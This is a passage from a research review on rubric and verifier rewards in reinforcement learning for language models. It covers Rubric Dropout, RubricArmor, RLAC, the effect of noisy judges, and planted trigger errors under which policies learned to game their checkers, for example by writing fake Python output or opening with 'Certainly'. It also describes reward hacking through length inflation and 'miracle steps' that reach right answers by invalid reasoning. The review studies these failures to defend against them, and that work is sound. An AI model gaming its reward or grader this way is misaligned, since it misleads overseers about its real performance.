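In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit without rewriting them. Many rubrics contain the same generic criteria, such as "well organized". Once a policy finds an easy way to satisfy one, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, it earns that reward on every prompt whose rubric includes the criterion. Rubric Dropout leaves out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so the shortcut earns reward only some of the time. All answers in a GRPO group are graded on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

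Suppose the method drops half the criteria. An answer that leads its group because of one criterion loses its whole lead about half the time, while an answer that is slightly better on ten criteria usually keeps about five of those advantages. Averaged over many steps, dropout preserves the relative size of the two leads before GRPO rescales them, but it makes the single-criterion lead a much noisier signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

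In one study, researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded the models' answers to prompts from other benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model without dropout, the medical score given by Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score given by GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In science, the score given by Sonnet fell about 22 points from its peak.

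The table gives the stronger judge's average score (%) over steps 400 to 600.

| Model size | Medical: no dropout | Medical: 30% | Medical: 50% | Science: no dropout | Science: 30% | Science: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped or made no difference in every comparison, but it only slowed the decline. With 50% dropout, the 8-billion-parameter science policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak. Its peak without dropout was 67.5%, ten points above the best late average in the table, so stopping training there would have helped more than dropout did. Finding the peak requires regular checks by a stronger judge, but dropout needs no additional judging, which makes it useful when developers don't know when to stop.

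In the medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little. Tyagi and colleagues' method, which shifts weight towards criteria that currently separate the policy's answers, scored lower still, at 27.0% compared with 28.2% for the unchanged rubric. Those criteria may be the ones the policy is learning to game. All the comparisons had one run per condition.

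Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the requirement disappears half the time. It scored better than ordinary dropout in both fields and at all three model sizes.

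No form of dropout can add a missing criterion. If a rubric never penalizes false claims, neither will any subset of it.

### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing rubric criteria before training starts. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and a rubric that checks only the name gives the answer full marks. In another, the rubric requires a definition of convergence but doesn't specify what the definition must contain, so a wrong definition passes.

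RubricArmor has a model write a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion in a rubric. A separate judge confirms that the defect is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision hasn't damaged the other criteria. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds but ends early after three in a row without an accepted change.

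The researchers measured rubric quality by how often a rubric gave the higher score to the answer known to be better in a pair. RubricArmor's rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, apparently because a model is better at finding flaws in a rubric when it has to exploit them. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so most of the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

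The evidence that this prevents hacking during training is indirect. Yang and colleagues point out that policies trained on their rubrics also did best on measures that correct for length and formatting, two common ways to inflate a score. But unlike the dropout study, they didn't track the gap between the scores of a training judge and a stronger judge. The attacks also end when training begins, and a policy may then find weaknesses the attacker missed.

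### Critics that train alongside the policy

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, keep the attacker active throughout training. They want an answer to meet every requirement that matters, including those that nobody has written down. In principle, the reward is the result on the requirement where the answer does worst:

$$r(x,y) = \min_{c}\, R(x,y,c)$$

Here $R(x,y,c)$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets requirement $c$ and 0 if it doesn't, so one failure brings the reward to 0, unlike in a weighted sum. Checking every requirement is impossible, so a second model, the critic, proposes one that the answer probably fails, and an external validator checks whether the answer meets it. If the answer fails, the critic earns the reward. Otherwise the policy does. Both models keep training.

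When RLAC is used to train a model to write short biographies, a critic picks out a claim that looks wrong and a validator checks it against Wikipedia. With Qwen3-8B and eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed 439,000 checks, while RLAC needed 77,000. A learned reward model with no external checks reached 72.3%. The validator also supplied the final scores, so the results could partly reflect the model adapting to the validator's errors.

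For programming tasks, the critic proposes test cases. RLAC trained on 2,000 problems and averaged 53.2 over several benchmarks, while a method that used the existing tests for about 22,000 problems averaged 52.3.

The critic has to keep learning, because a policy soon adapts to a fixed one. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a frozen critic wrote less, which gave it a slightly higher share of correct claims than one trained with a learning critic (82.5% against 81.7%). But its biographies averaged 17.8 correct claims, down from 19.6 before training, while the other policy's averaged 21.6. In programming, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9%.

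The validator matters even more. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the policy ended up slightly worse than before training. RLAC therefore suits tasks where a program or a trusted reference can check a specific claim, even though no program can grade the whole answer. Writing formal specifications might be one such task. Misu and colleagues test whether a contract excludes wrong outputs, and a critic could choose the outputs for tests like these.

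## How scoring errors change what training produces

RLAC stopped working when its validator gave random verdicts, but most verifiers and judges are wrong less often. The harm from their errors depends on the error rate, and even more on whether the policy can learn to cause the errors.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Let $r^*$ be the reward an answer deserves, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward it actually gets. The false positive rate $\rho^+$ is the chance that a wrong answer passes, and the false negative rate $\rho^-$ is the chance that a correct one fails. Suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a correct one earns $1-\rho^-$. Gupta and Joshi combine the two cases:

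$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward, which removes the constant $\rho^+$. What remains is the correct signal multiplied by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

This number, called Youden's index ($J$), is the chance that a correct answer passes minus the chance that a wrong one does. $J$ is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a coin toss.

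| Scorer | False positives | False negatives | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, maths answers | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 |
| Judge, maths answers | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 |
| Weak judge, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.829 |

The first two rows both come from MATH-500, so they are comparable. The checker keeps about 90% of the signal, and the judge keeps about half.

The third row is not comparable with the others because its errors are in verdicts on single criteria, and a reward adds up many such verdicts. Its $J$ of 0.829 is also probably too high. $J$ should be calculated from separate error rates for the criteria an answer meets and those it doesn't, but the two error figures appear to be shares of all criteria. They add up to 17.1%, exactly how often this judge disagreed with the panel of frontier models in Scale AI's rubric study. The figures for science, 19.8% and 4.4%, also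 add up to the disagreement rate there. If the answers meet a share $s$ of the criteria, the error rates are $0.103/(1-s)$ for unmet criteria and $0.068/s$ for met ones, and $J$ can't exceed 0.66 for any $s$.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes false positives more harmful on hard prompts. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If 5% of a policy's answers are correct, this difference is 4.59 with perfect verdicts. It falls to 4.33 with the rule-based checker and to 1.05, or 23% of the original, with the maths judge. The judge rewards so many wrong answers that $\sigma$ more than doubles.

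In this example, 88% of the answers that the judge accepts are wrong. Training still moves in the right direction, because a correct answer is more likely to pass than a wrong one. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) recommends measuring separately how trustworthy acceptances and rejections are. For example, a program that fails a programming problem's public tests is wrong, but many programs that pass are also wrong.

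### Above, at and below zero

To predict where training ends up, Rad and colleagues follow the probability $p$ that the policy gives a wrong answer. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every other factor on the right is positive or zero, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers become steadily rarer. At zero, the verdicts carry no information about correctness and training has no direction. Below zero, wrong answers pass more often than correct ones, and the policy unlearns what it could do.

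The equation implies that random errors change the speed of learning but not its outcome, as long as $J$ is positive. If $J$ is 0.5, training would take roughly twice as many steps. Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping test verdicts at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. The table shows accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

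| False positives | False negatives | $J$ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. The two runs with a $J$ of 0.3 also show that false positives cost more than false negatives. The $J/\sigma$ formula accounts for this. At the untrained model's accuracy it gives a difference in advantage of 1.56 for the run with only false negatives and 0.68 for the run with only false positives. (Rad and colleagues point instead to how fast errors disappear late in training, but by that measure the run without false negatives should have done better.)

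The experiment is weaker evidence that random errors leave the final result unchanged, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tried to close such a gap on GSM8K with more computation, but the gap persisted. The extra computation went to more attempts per prompt, however, rather than longer training. Many training setups also penalize the policy for moving far from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that the policy then settles where this penalty balances the reward, and that a lower $J$ leaves it with more wrong answers however long it trains.

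Training can compensate for scoring errors if their rates are known. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often the reward marks a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, and adjusts the learning signal accordingly. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics. However, a related correction failed when the wrong labels correlated with the model's own mistakes, even though it was given the true error rate.

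### Flipping 40% of the rewards

The best-known experiment on random errors had more encouraging results. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with proximal policy optimization. For a random 40% of the questions, they reversed the rewards, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. Training failed when they reversed the rewards for 50% of the questions, where $J$ is 0.

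A second experiment makes this tolerance less impressive. Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases common in good solutions, such as "First I need to", and never checked its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space. Lv and colleagues conclude that training mostly brings out reasoning the model had already learned. If so, most of the rise from 5% required no information about correctness. Checking the answers raised the peak 5.64 points above the result for phrases alone. With 40% of the rewards reversed, the gain was only 1.81 points. The comparison is rough because it uses single peak scores, but it suggests that the errors removed most of the benefit of checking.

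The tolerance also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4.

The effect of scoring errors also depends on how they are distributed within a group. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they expected errors on single answers to do little harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of programming tasks that found errors on single answers did more harm. In that study, reversing up to 15% of whole groups kept the best score within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's arithmetic may explain this. If all eight answers in a group are correct, reversing all eight rewards leaves them equal, and the policy learns nothing from the group. Reversing only one reward gives that correct answer an advantage of −2.65.

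### Gains from random rewards

In May 2025, researchers reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. In theory, a policy that gets random rewards should not improve. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* placed the result among a number of papers that cast doubt on what RLVR contributes to open models in mathematics.

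Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations. The original researchers pointed to GRPO's clipping rule, which can keep random updates from cancelling out, so that they strengthen habits the model already has, in this case reasoning in code. A second group blamed contamination: the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. A third group argued that the effect of clipping is too small and that strong models benefit regardless of family.

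*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that gains from noisy or random rewards did not transfer to Llama or OLMo, two other families of open models. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, so the effect is not limited to Qwen, and its cause is still disputed.

The dispute matters because 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed used a Qwen model. A Qwen2.5 model that improves on MATH-500 under a faulty reward may have improved for reasons unrelated to the reward. Lv and colleagues' main result comes from this model family and benchmark, and their Llama model did much worse.

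### Errors that a policy can trigger

The derivation of $J$ assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. But real verifiers tend to make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature, such as an unusual format or a confident opening. If the mistake earns reward, the policy can learn to produce that feature and so make the error more frequent, which it can't do with random errors.

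$J$ describes how a scorer performs on one set of answers, so it can change as training changes the answers. Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts every answer containing a certain word, and 1% of the policy's wrong answers contain it. $J$ is then 0.99. If the policy learns to use the word in every answer, all its wrong answers pass and $J$ falls to 0, even though the checker hasn't changed.

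In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of this kind in a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps and measured how often each model's first answer to new sums was correct.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
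| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The "Certainly" models opened with that word and then mostly worked through the sum as before. Once almost every output passed, the rewards no longer differed and learning stalled. The "python" models wrote what looked like Python code, which was never run, and made up its output. For the sum above, one model gave about −33 instead of 79.637. Training reinforced this behaviour until the models could no longer add.

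To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured the average advantage that outputs containing a phrase would get from a perfect checker. A positive value means that the phrase tends to appear in correct answers. They trained a separate model for each of 51 trigger phrases, including these four:

| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | True advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
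| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

Training collapses when a common phrase appears with wrong answers. The "reason step by" model, for instance, learned to repeat the prompt. If such a phrase is rare, the reward for correct answers eliminates it before it can spread. Phrases that appear with correct answers spread even if they start out rare, and they cause a plateau. Similarly, CHERRL's policies first exploited the biases that accompanied good answers.

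This makes it hard to use the error rate to predict how much training will suffer. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the tolerance so that the checker accepted near misses only above the correct answer, or only below it, the checker made fewer errors at the start but training went worse. They attribute this to the one-sided tolerance, which taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The "python" error did not affect a model already trained to follow instructions, because that model never wrote the word.

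When the trigger "python" earned the false reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. A policy that relies on such a trigger can earn only about half the possible reward, while one that learns to add can earn nearly all of it. Randomly removing rubric criteria may slow hacking for a similar reason.

False negatives that depend on a feature of the answer do less damage, because a policy can often avoid that feature. When a checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy still improved, though later. OLMo instead repeated English words in a way that confused the language detector.

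Using a perfect checker at every tenth step largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

These experiments used one arithmetic task and errors designed to be easy to find. Errors that occur naturally can be harmless. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which a leaky test suite for short Python programs inflated the training reward but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points, and the false positives did not grow over 800 steps. But a weak specification can be as exploitable as a trigger word, since Tan's policy could return 0 whenever the contract allowed it. The arithmetic results are firmer evidence than the tolerance for reversed rewards on MATH-500, because the researchers avoided contamination by generating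 new sums and saw the same pattern in two model families.

### Whether a cheap judge is good enough

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, a study from September 2026, found that inexpensive judges can train policies well, even though judges make errors that policies can exploit. The researchers had 52 models grade answers to HealthBench prompts, compared their verdicts with those of Claude Opus 4.6, and chose 12 of the models as training judges. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models of three sizes on HealthBench and the largest also on PRBench, a set of legal and financial tasks with expert rubrics. Three frontier models then graded the trained policies against the benchmarks' rubrics.

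The table gives scores on the hard HealthBench prompts for some of the judges. Agreement is the F1 score, which is high only if the frontier models confirm most of the credits a judge gives and the judge gives most of the credits they give.

| Training judge | Agreement | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.31 | – | 0.20 |
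| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – | – |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Across all tests of the 8-billion-parameter policy, Gemma 4 26B came within 0.010 of the best training judge on average. Grading with it cost 98.8% less than grading with the frontier models, mainly because each token was cheaper. A second rule, choosing the cheapest judge that is at least 80% accurate, saved 99.7% with an average gap of 0.027. On the mixture of hard and easier HealthBench prompts, however, this rule captured only 46% of the available improvement.

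The researchers chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well the policies trained with it scored, so its gap could be larger on a new task. They didn't train with a frontier judge because the grading would have cost too much. The study therefore shows that some cheap judges do about as well as the others it tested, including the fairly expensive Grok 4.20, but it doesn't show that they match frontier judges.

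Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier models as often as Gemma 4 26B did, but the policies trained with it as the judge ended up worse than before training. Both judges have a $J$ of about 0.6 if answers meet about 40% of the criteria, as the frontier models judged on a similar sample. The researchers could not find out why Qwen3 8B's policies got worse. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the smallest policy's answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one. Screening on a fixed set of answers can thus exclude some of the worst judges, but it would not have excluded Qwen3 8B.

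This study and Scale AI's finding that policies exploit weak judges can both be right, partly because a cheap judge in this study isn't necessarily a weak one in Scale AI's. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Scale AI's study, is one of the cheap judges here, and its screening cost about 5% as much as Claude Opus 4.6's.

In Scale AI's medical runs, the policy that exploited a truly weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, still finished only 0.039 below the policy trained with the strong judge on HealthBench. That gap is similar in size to those in the September study. A policy can improve while exploiting its judge, and its final score shows only the net effect.

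The September runs may also have been too short for the decline to appear. They lasted about 100 steps on HealthBench and 50 on PRBench, whereas the medical declines in Scale AI's weak-judge run and for the largest Rubric Dropout policy began only after 200 steps or more. (The batches may differ in size, so the step counts are only roughly comparable.)

The frontier models in the September study graded answers with the same kind of rubric that the policies had trained on, so the scores can't show harm that the rubrics leave out. The researchers did not test for reward hacking, but they noticed that the answers grew longer. On PRBench, the average length rose from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000, and by the end between 35% and 96% of the answers were cut off. Judges without a rubric might have rated these answers lower, as they did in Scale AI's study.

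## Comparing rubric and verifier rewards on the same tasks

Neither the cheap-judge study nor the one by Gunjal and colleagues included a policy trained with a verifier. To test whether a rubric trains a better policy than a verifier does, researchers need tasks that both can score. They also need to train the same model on the same prompts with the same amount of compute, changing only the reward. Few studies come close to this, and those that do use small models.

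### Logic problems with machine-checked steps

*Rubric as Reward*, a 2026 workshop paper, trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO to read some premises and decide whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. It tests five rewards, which combine answer checks, format checks, steps checked by the solver Z3 and criteria scored by a judge in different ways.

To check a step, the software gives Z3 the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If they can't all be true at once, the step is valid. For example, if the premises are that all cats are mammals and that Tom is a cat, a policy's conclusion that Tom is a mammal passes, because the premises can't both be true if he isn't a mammal. The step fails if the policy concludes that Tom is black, since Z3 can find a case where both premises are true and Tom is not black.

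The policy trained with the best-performing reward answered 86 of 166 hard test questions correctly (51.8%), compared with 75 (45.2%) for the baseline. With so few questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.9 percentage points, so luck could account for much of the 6.6-point gain. All five policies started from the same model, but it is unclear from the published abstract whether they used equal amounts of compute.

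The best-performing reward was a rubric that used only program-checkable criteria and needed no judge. It scored these criteria separately, with weights, and outperformed a reward that merged the same checks into one composite. GRPO uses only the total reward, so separating the checks can matter only if it changes that total, for instance by giving credit for valid steps when the final answer is wrong.

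Training improved the qualities that programs check but worsened the softer, judged ones. The researchers call this tradeoff an "optimization tax". Policies with nearly the same accuracy also differed substantially in the quality of their reasoning.

Other work on logic problems also uses a verifier to reward reasoning. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) has the policy write each step in a structured format with a logical formula. A parser translates the formulas for Lean, Z3 or another prover, which checks each conclusion. The policy writes the formulas itself, so a valid formula may still misstate the sentence it stands for.

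*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) compared solvers with a judge, GPT-5.5, on 2,000 steps written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The solvers reached a definite verdict on 1,957 steps, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them on 1,952 of those. On steps this simple, a judge adds almost nothing to a solver's verdict. The agreement is also weak evidence of how well GPT-5.5 would work as a reward, because the steps came from a frozen model that could not learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

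### Right answers from invalid reasoning

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get −827, and on the next line gives the correct answer, 73. An answer checker gives this solution full reward. The paper calls such unexplained jumps to the correct answer "miracle steps".

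Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with an answer checker and had four annotators read its solutions to problems from four benchmarks. The annotators found six kinds of bad reasoning that had led to right answers. The most common was ignoring a condition, for example by dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero.

To find out where miracle steps come from, the researchers had the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely responses. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of bad reasoning. This suggests that the model had memorized many of the answers, though the evidence is only a correlation. An answer checker gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model recalled it or reasoned its way to it.

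For the rubric reward, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, with points for checking conditions, covering every case, linking each step to the next and so on. Gemini then graded sample solutions, and the researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the grades. Its predictions served as the reward. Among the solutions with correct answers that this judge gave full marks, 17.6% had flawed reasoning.

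Both policies started from Qwen3-4B-Base and trained on the same roughly 9,000 problems for 200 steps, with eight attempts per problem. Training with the rubric reward took more compute in total, because the rubric policy wrote longer solutions and its judge also had to be trained.

| Measure | Answer checker | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024: correct answer in at least one of 1,024 attempts | about 58% | about 84% |
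| AIME 2024: the same, with sound reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Solutions with miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Solutions that ignore a condition | 232 | 113 |
| Solutions with an unproven assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Solutions with an error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The last row got worse, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer derivations with more room for small slips.

The AIME gain looks larger than it is. The contest has 30 problems, so 26.7% is 8 problems and 62.6% is about 19. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one with a probability of

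$$1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 0.64$$

The first row of the table is therefore weak evidence about mathematical ability. More importantly, the rubric policy also led at every smaller number of attempts and on all four benchmarks, whether or not sound reasoning was required.

Gemini decided which solutions were sound, but it had also written the rubrics and the grades used to train the judge. To test for bias, annotators reviewed about 860 correct answers. Gemini rejected 17% of the solutions they accepted, and the rate was nearly the same for both policies. The annotators found the reasoning sound in 304 of 457 correct answers from the rubric policy (67%) and 251 of 403 from the other policy (62%). The researchers collected this sample to test Gemini, not to compare the policies, but it suggests that the reasoning behind correct answers improved much less than the headline figures imply.

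The rubric policy also learned indirectly from Gemini, a much stronger model, while the other policy learned only from the answer key. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of the rubric. Training a third policy on Gemini's grades without a rubric would have helped, but they considered it too expensive.

### Science questions graded against documents

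Bhattarai and colleagues give a mathematical version of the argument that rubrics carry more information than a pass-or-fail verdict. Five yes-or-no criteria can produce up to 32 different rewards instead of two. They also average out some of the judge's errors. If the error on each criterion is independent and has variance $\tau^2$, the variance of the total reward is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

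The five criteria in the acidosis example had weights of 1, 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The variance of their weighted average is therefore smaller than that of a single verdict by a factor of $3.9^2/3.39$, or about 4.5. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the criteria share, such as those from a judge's bias toward confident answers.

Bhattarai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on model-generated questions based on about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, scored answers using the source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria, while Llama received only the question. On held-out questions, the rubric score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. A copy of Llama trained to imitate answers from the same documents reached 41.8%. The same judge supplied both the training reward and these scores, so the trained model may have learned the judge's quirks.

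The researchers also tested the policy on four benchmarks with fixed answers:

| Benchmark | Before training (%) | After rubric training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| GPQA Main (science) | 25.2 | 33.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (harder science) | 24.2 | 32.3 |

These gains don't depend on a judge. However, the untrained model did no better than guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, so some of the improvement may come from learning to follow the answer format. The study includes only one run and no policy trained with an answer checker, so it doesn't show which reward would have raised these benchmark scores more.

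*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* presents its method as an improvement on RLVR. The method uses rubrics both to score answers and to guide the policy towards better ones, so a gain could come from either use.

### Proofs in ordinary language

Many proof problems have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a large model to write proofs in ordinary language and used another model to grade them. The same rubric applies to every problem and gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

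Mathematicians graded an initial set of proofs, and the judge earned reward for matching their grades. But the judge could give a bad proof the right grade while inventing the errors that justified it. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge to check whether the reported errors were real, and multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's score. The second judge's average quality score for the first judge's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss in grading accuracy.

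The policy has to write a proof and then grade it. If $s$ is the judge's grade for the proof, $s'$ the policy's own grade and $m$ the quality of its self-review, the reward for correctly formatted output is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

| Judge's grade | Policy's own grade | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
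| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A rubric reward gives a policy some credit for reporting that it can't prove the theorem, while a plain pass-or-fail reward doesn't penalize it for falsely claiming success.

Using a search that kept a pool of proofs and refined them for up to 16 rounds, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so these results don't depend on the judge used in training. They show that training on a judge's score can work even at a very high level of mathematics. But Shao and colleagues didn't train a matching model on final answers for comparison, and it is unknown how much of the success came from the search.

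In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model more than 100 times smaller. They first trained it to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then used reinforcement learning on about 5,000 Olympiad-style problems filtered by difficulty. For each problem, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a grading scheme from 0 to 7 points, with partial credit for intermediate results and lists of mistakes that earn no points. GPT-OSS-20B graded the proofs during training.

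The judge's grades differed from Gemini's by an average of 1.2 points, after adjusting for how generous each was on a given problem. Showing the judge a reference proof made its grading slightly worse, but Gunjal and colleagues found that reference answers helped in medicine.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench (%) | ProofBench (%) | IMO-AnswerBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
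| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Nearly all the progress on IMO-ProofBench came from imitation, but on ProofBench the rubric stage added 11.6 points. Gemini 3 Pro, which had written the training rubrics, also graded both benchmarks. A person compared a sample of proofs with Gemini's grades and found no clear sign of reward hacking, although the grades were sometimes slightly too high.

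IMO-AnswerBench is the most informative column because it scores final answers, which Qu and colleagues never used as a reward. Accuracy rose by ten points during the rubric stage, but some of that gain may have come from shorter attempts. Imitation training had left the model prone to overlong attempts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and early in reinforcement learning about 60% of them hit the length limit. Later training shortened the attempts, which would help the model reach an answer under almost any reward.

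Qu and colleagues didn't train a second policy with an answer checker for comparison. The public version of their setup, Hugging Face's *QED Math Environment*, could be used to make that comparison on problems with both a proof and a final answer. If a problem comes with a grading scheme, the software sends the proof to a judge and divides the grade by 7. Otherwise, it sends the final answer to a rule-based checker. Another option replaces any grade from 1 through 5 with a 1, which would help show how much partial credit contributes.

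### Rubrics in Lean training

We found no controlled comparison of rubric and verifier rewards for formal proofs. The nearest case is *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), ByteDance's theorem-proving system, which uses a rubric for one of its models but not for the one that writes the Lean proofs.

The proof-writing model gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and −1 if it doesn't. During training, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, and its tool calls fell from about 15 per attempt to about 10. This reward worked partly because the developers had removed the problems that the model could never solve and those it solved easily.

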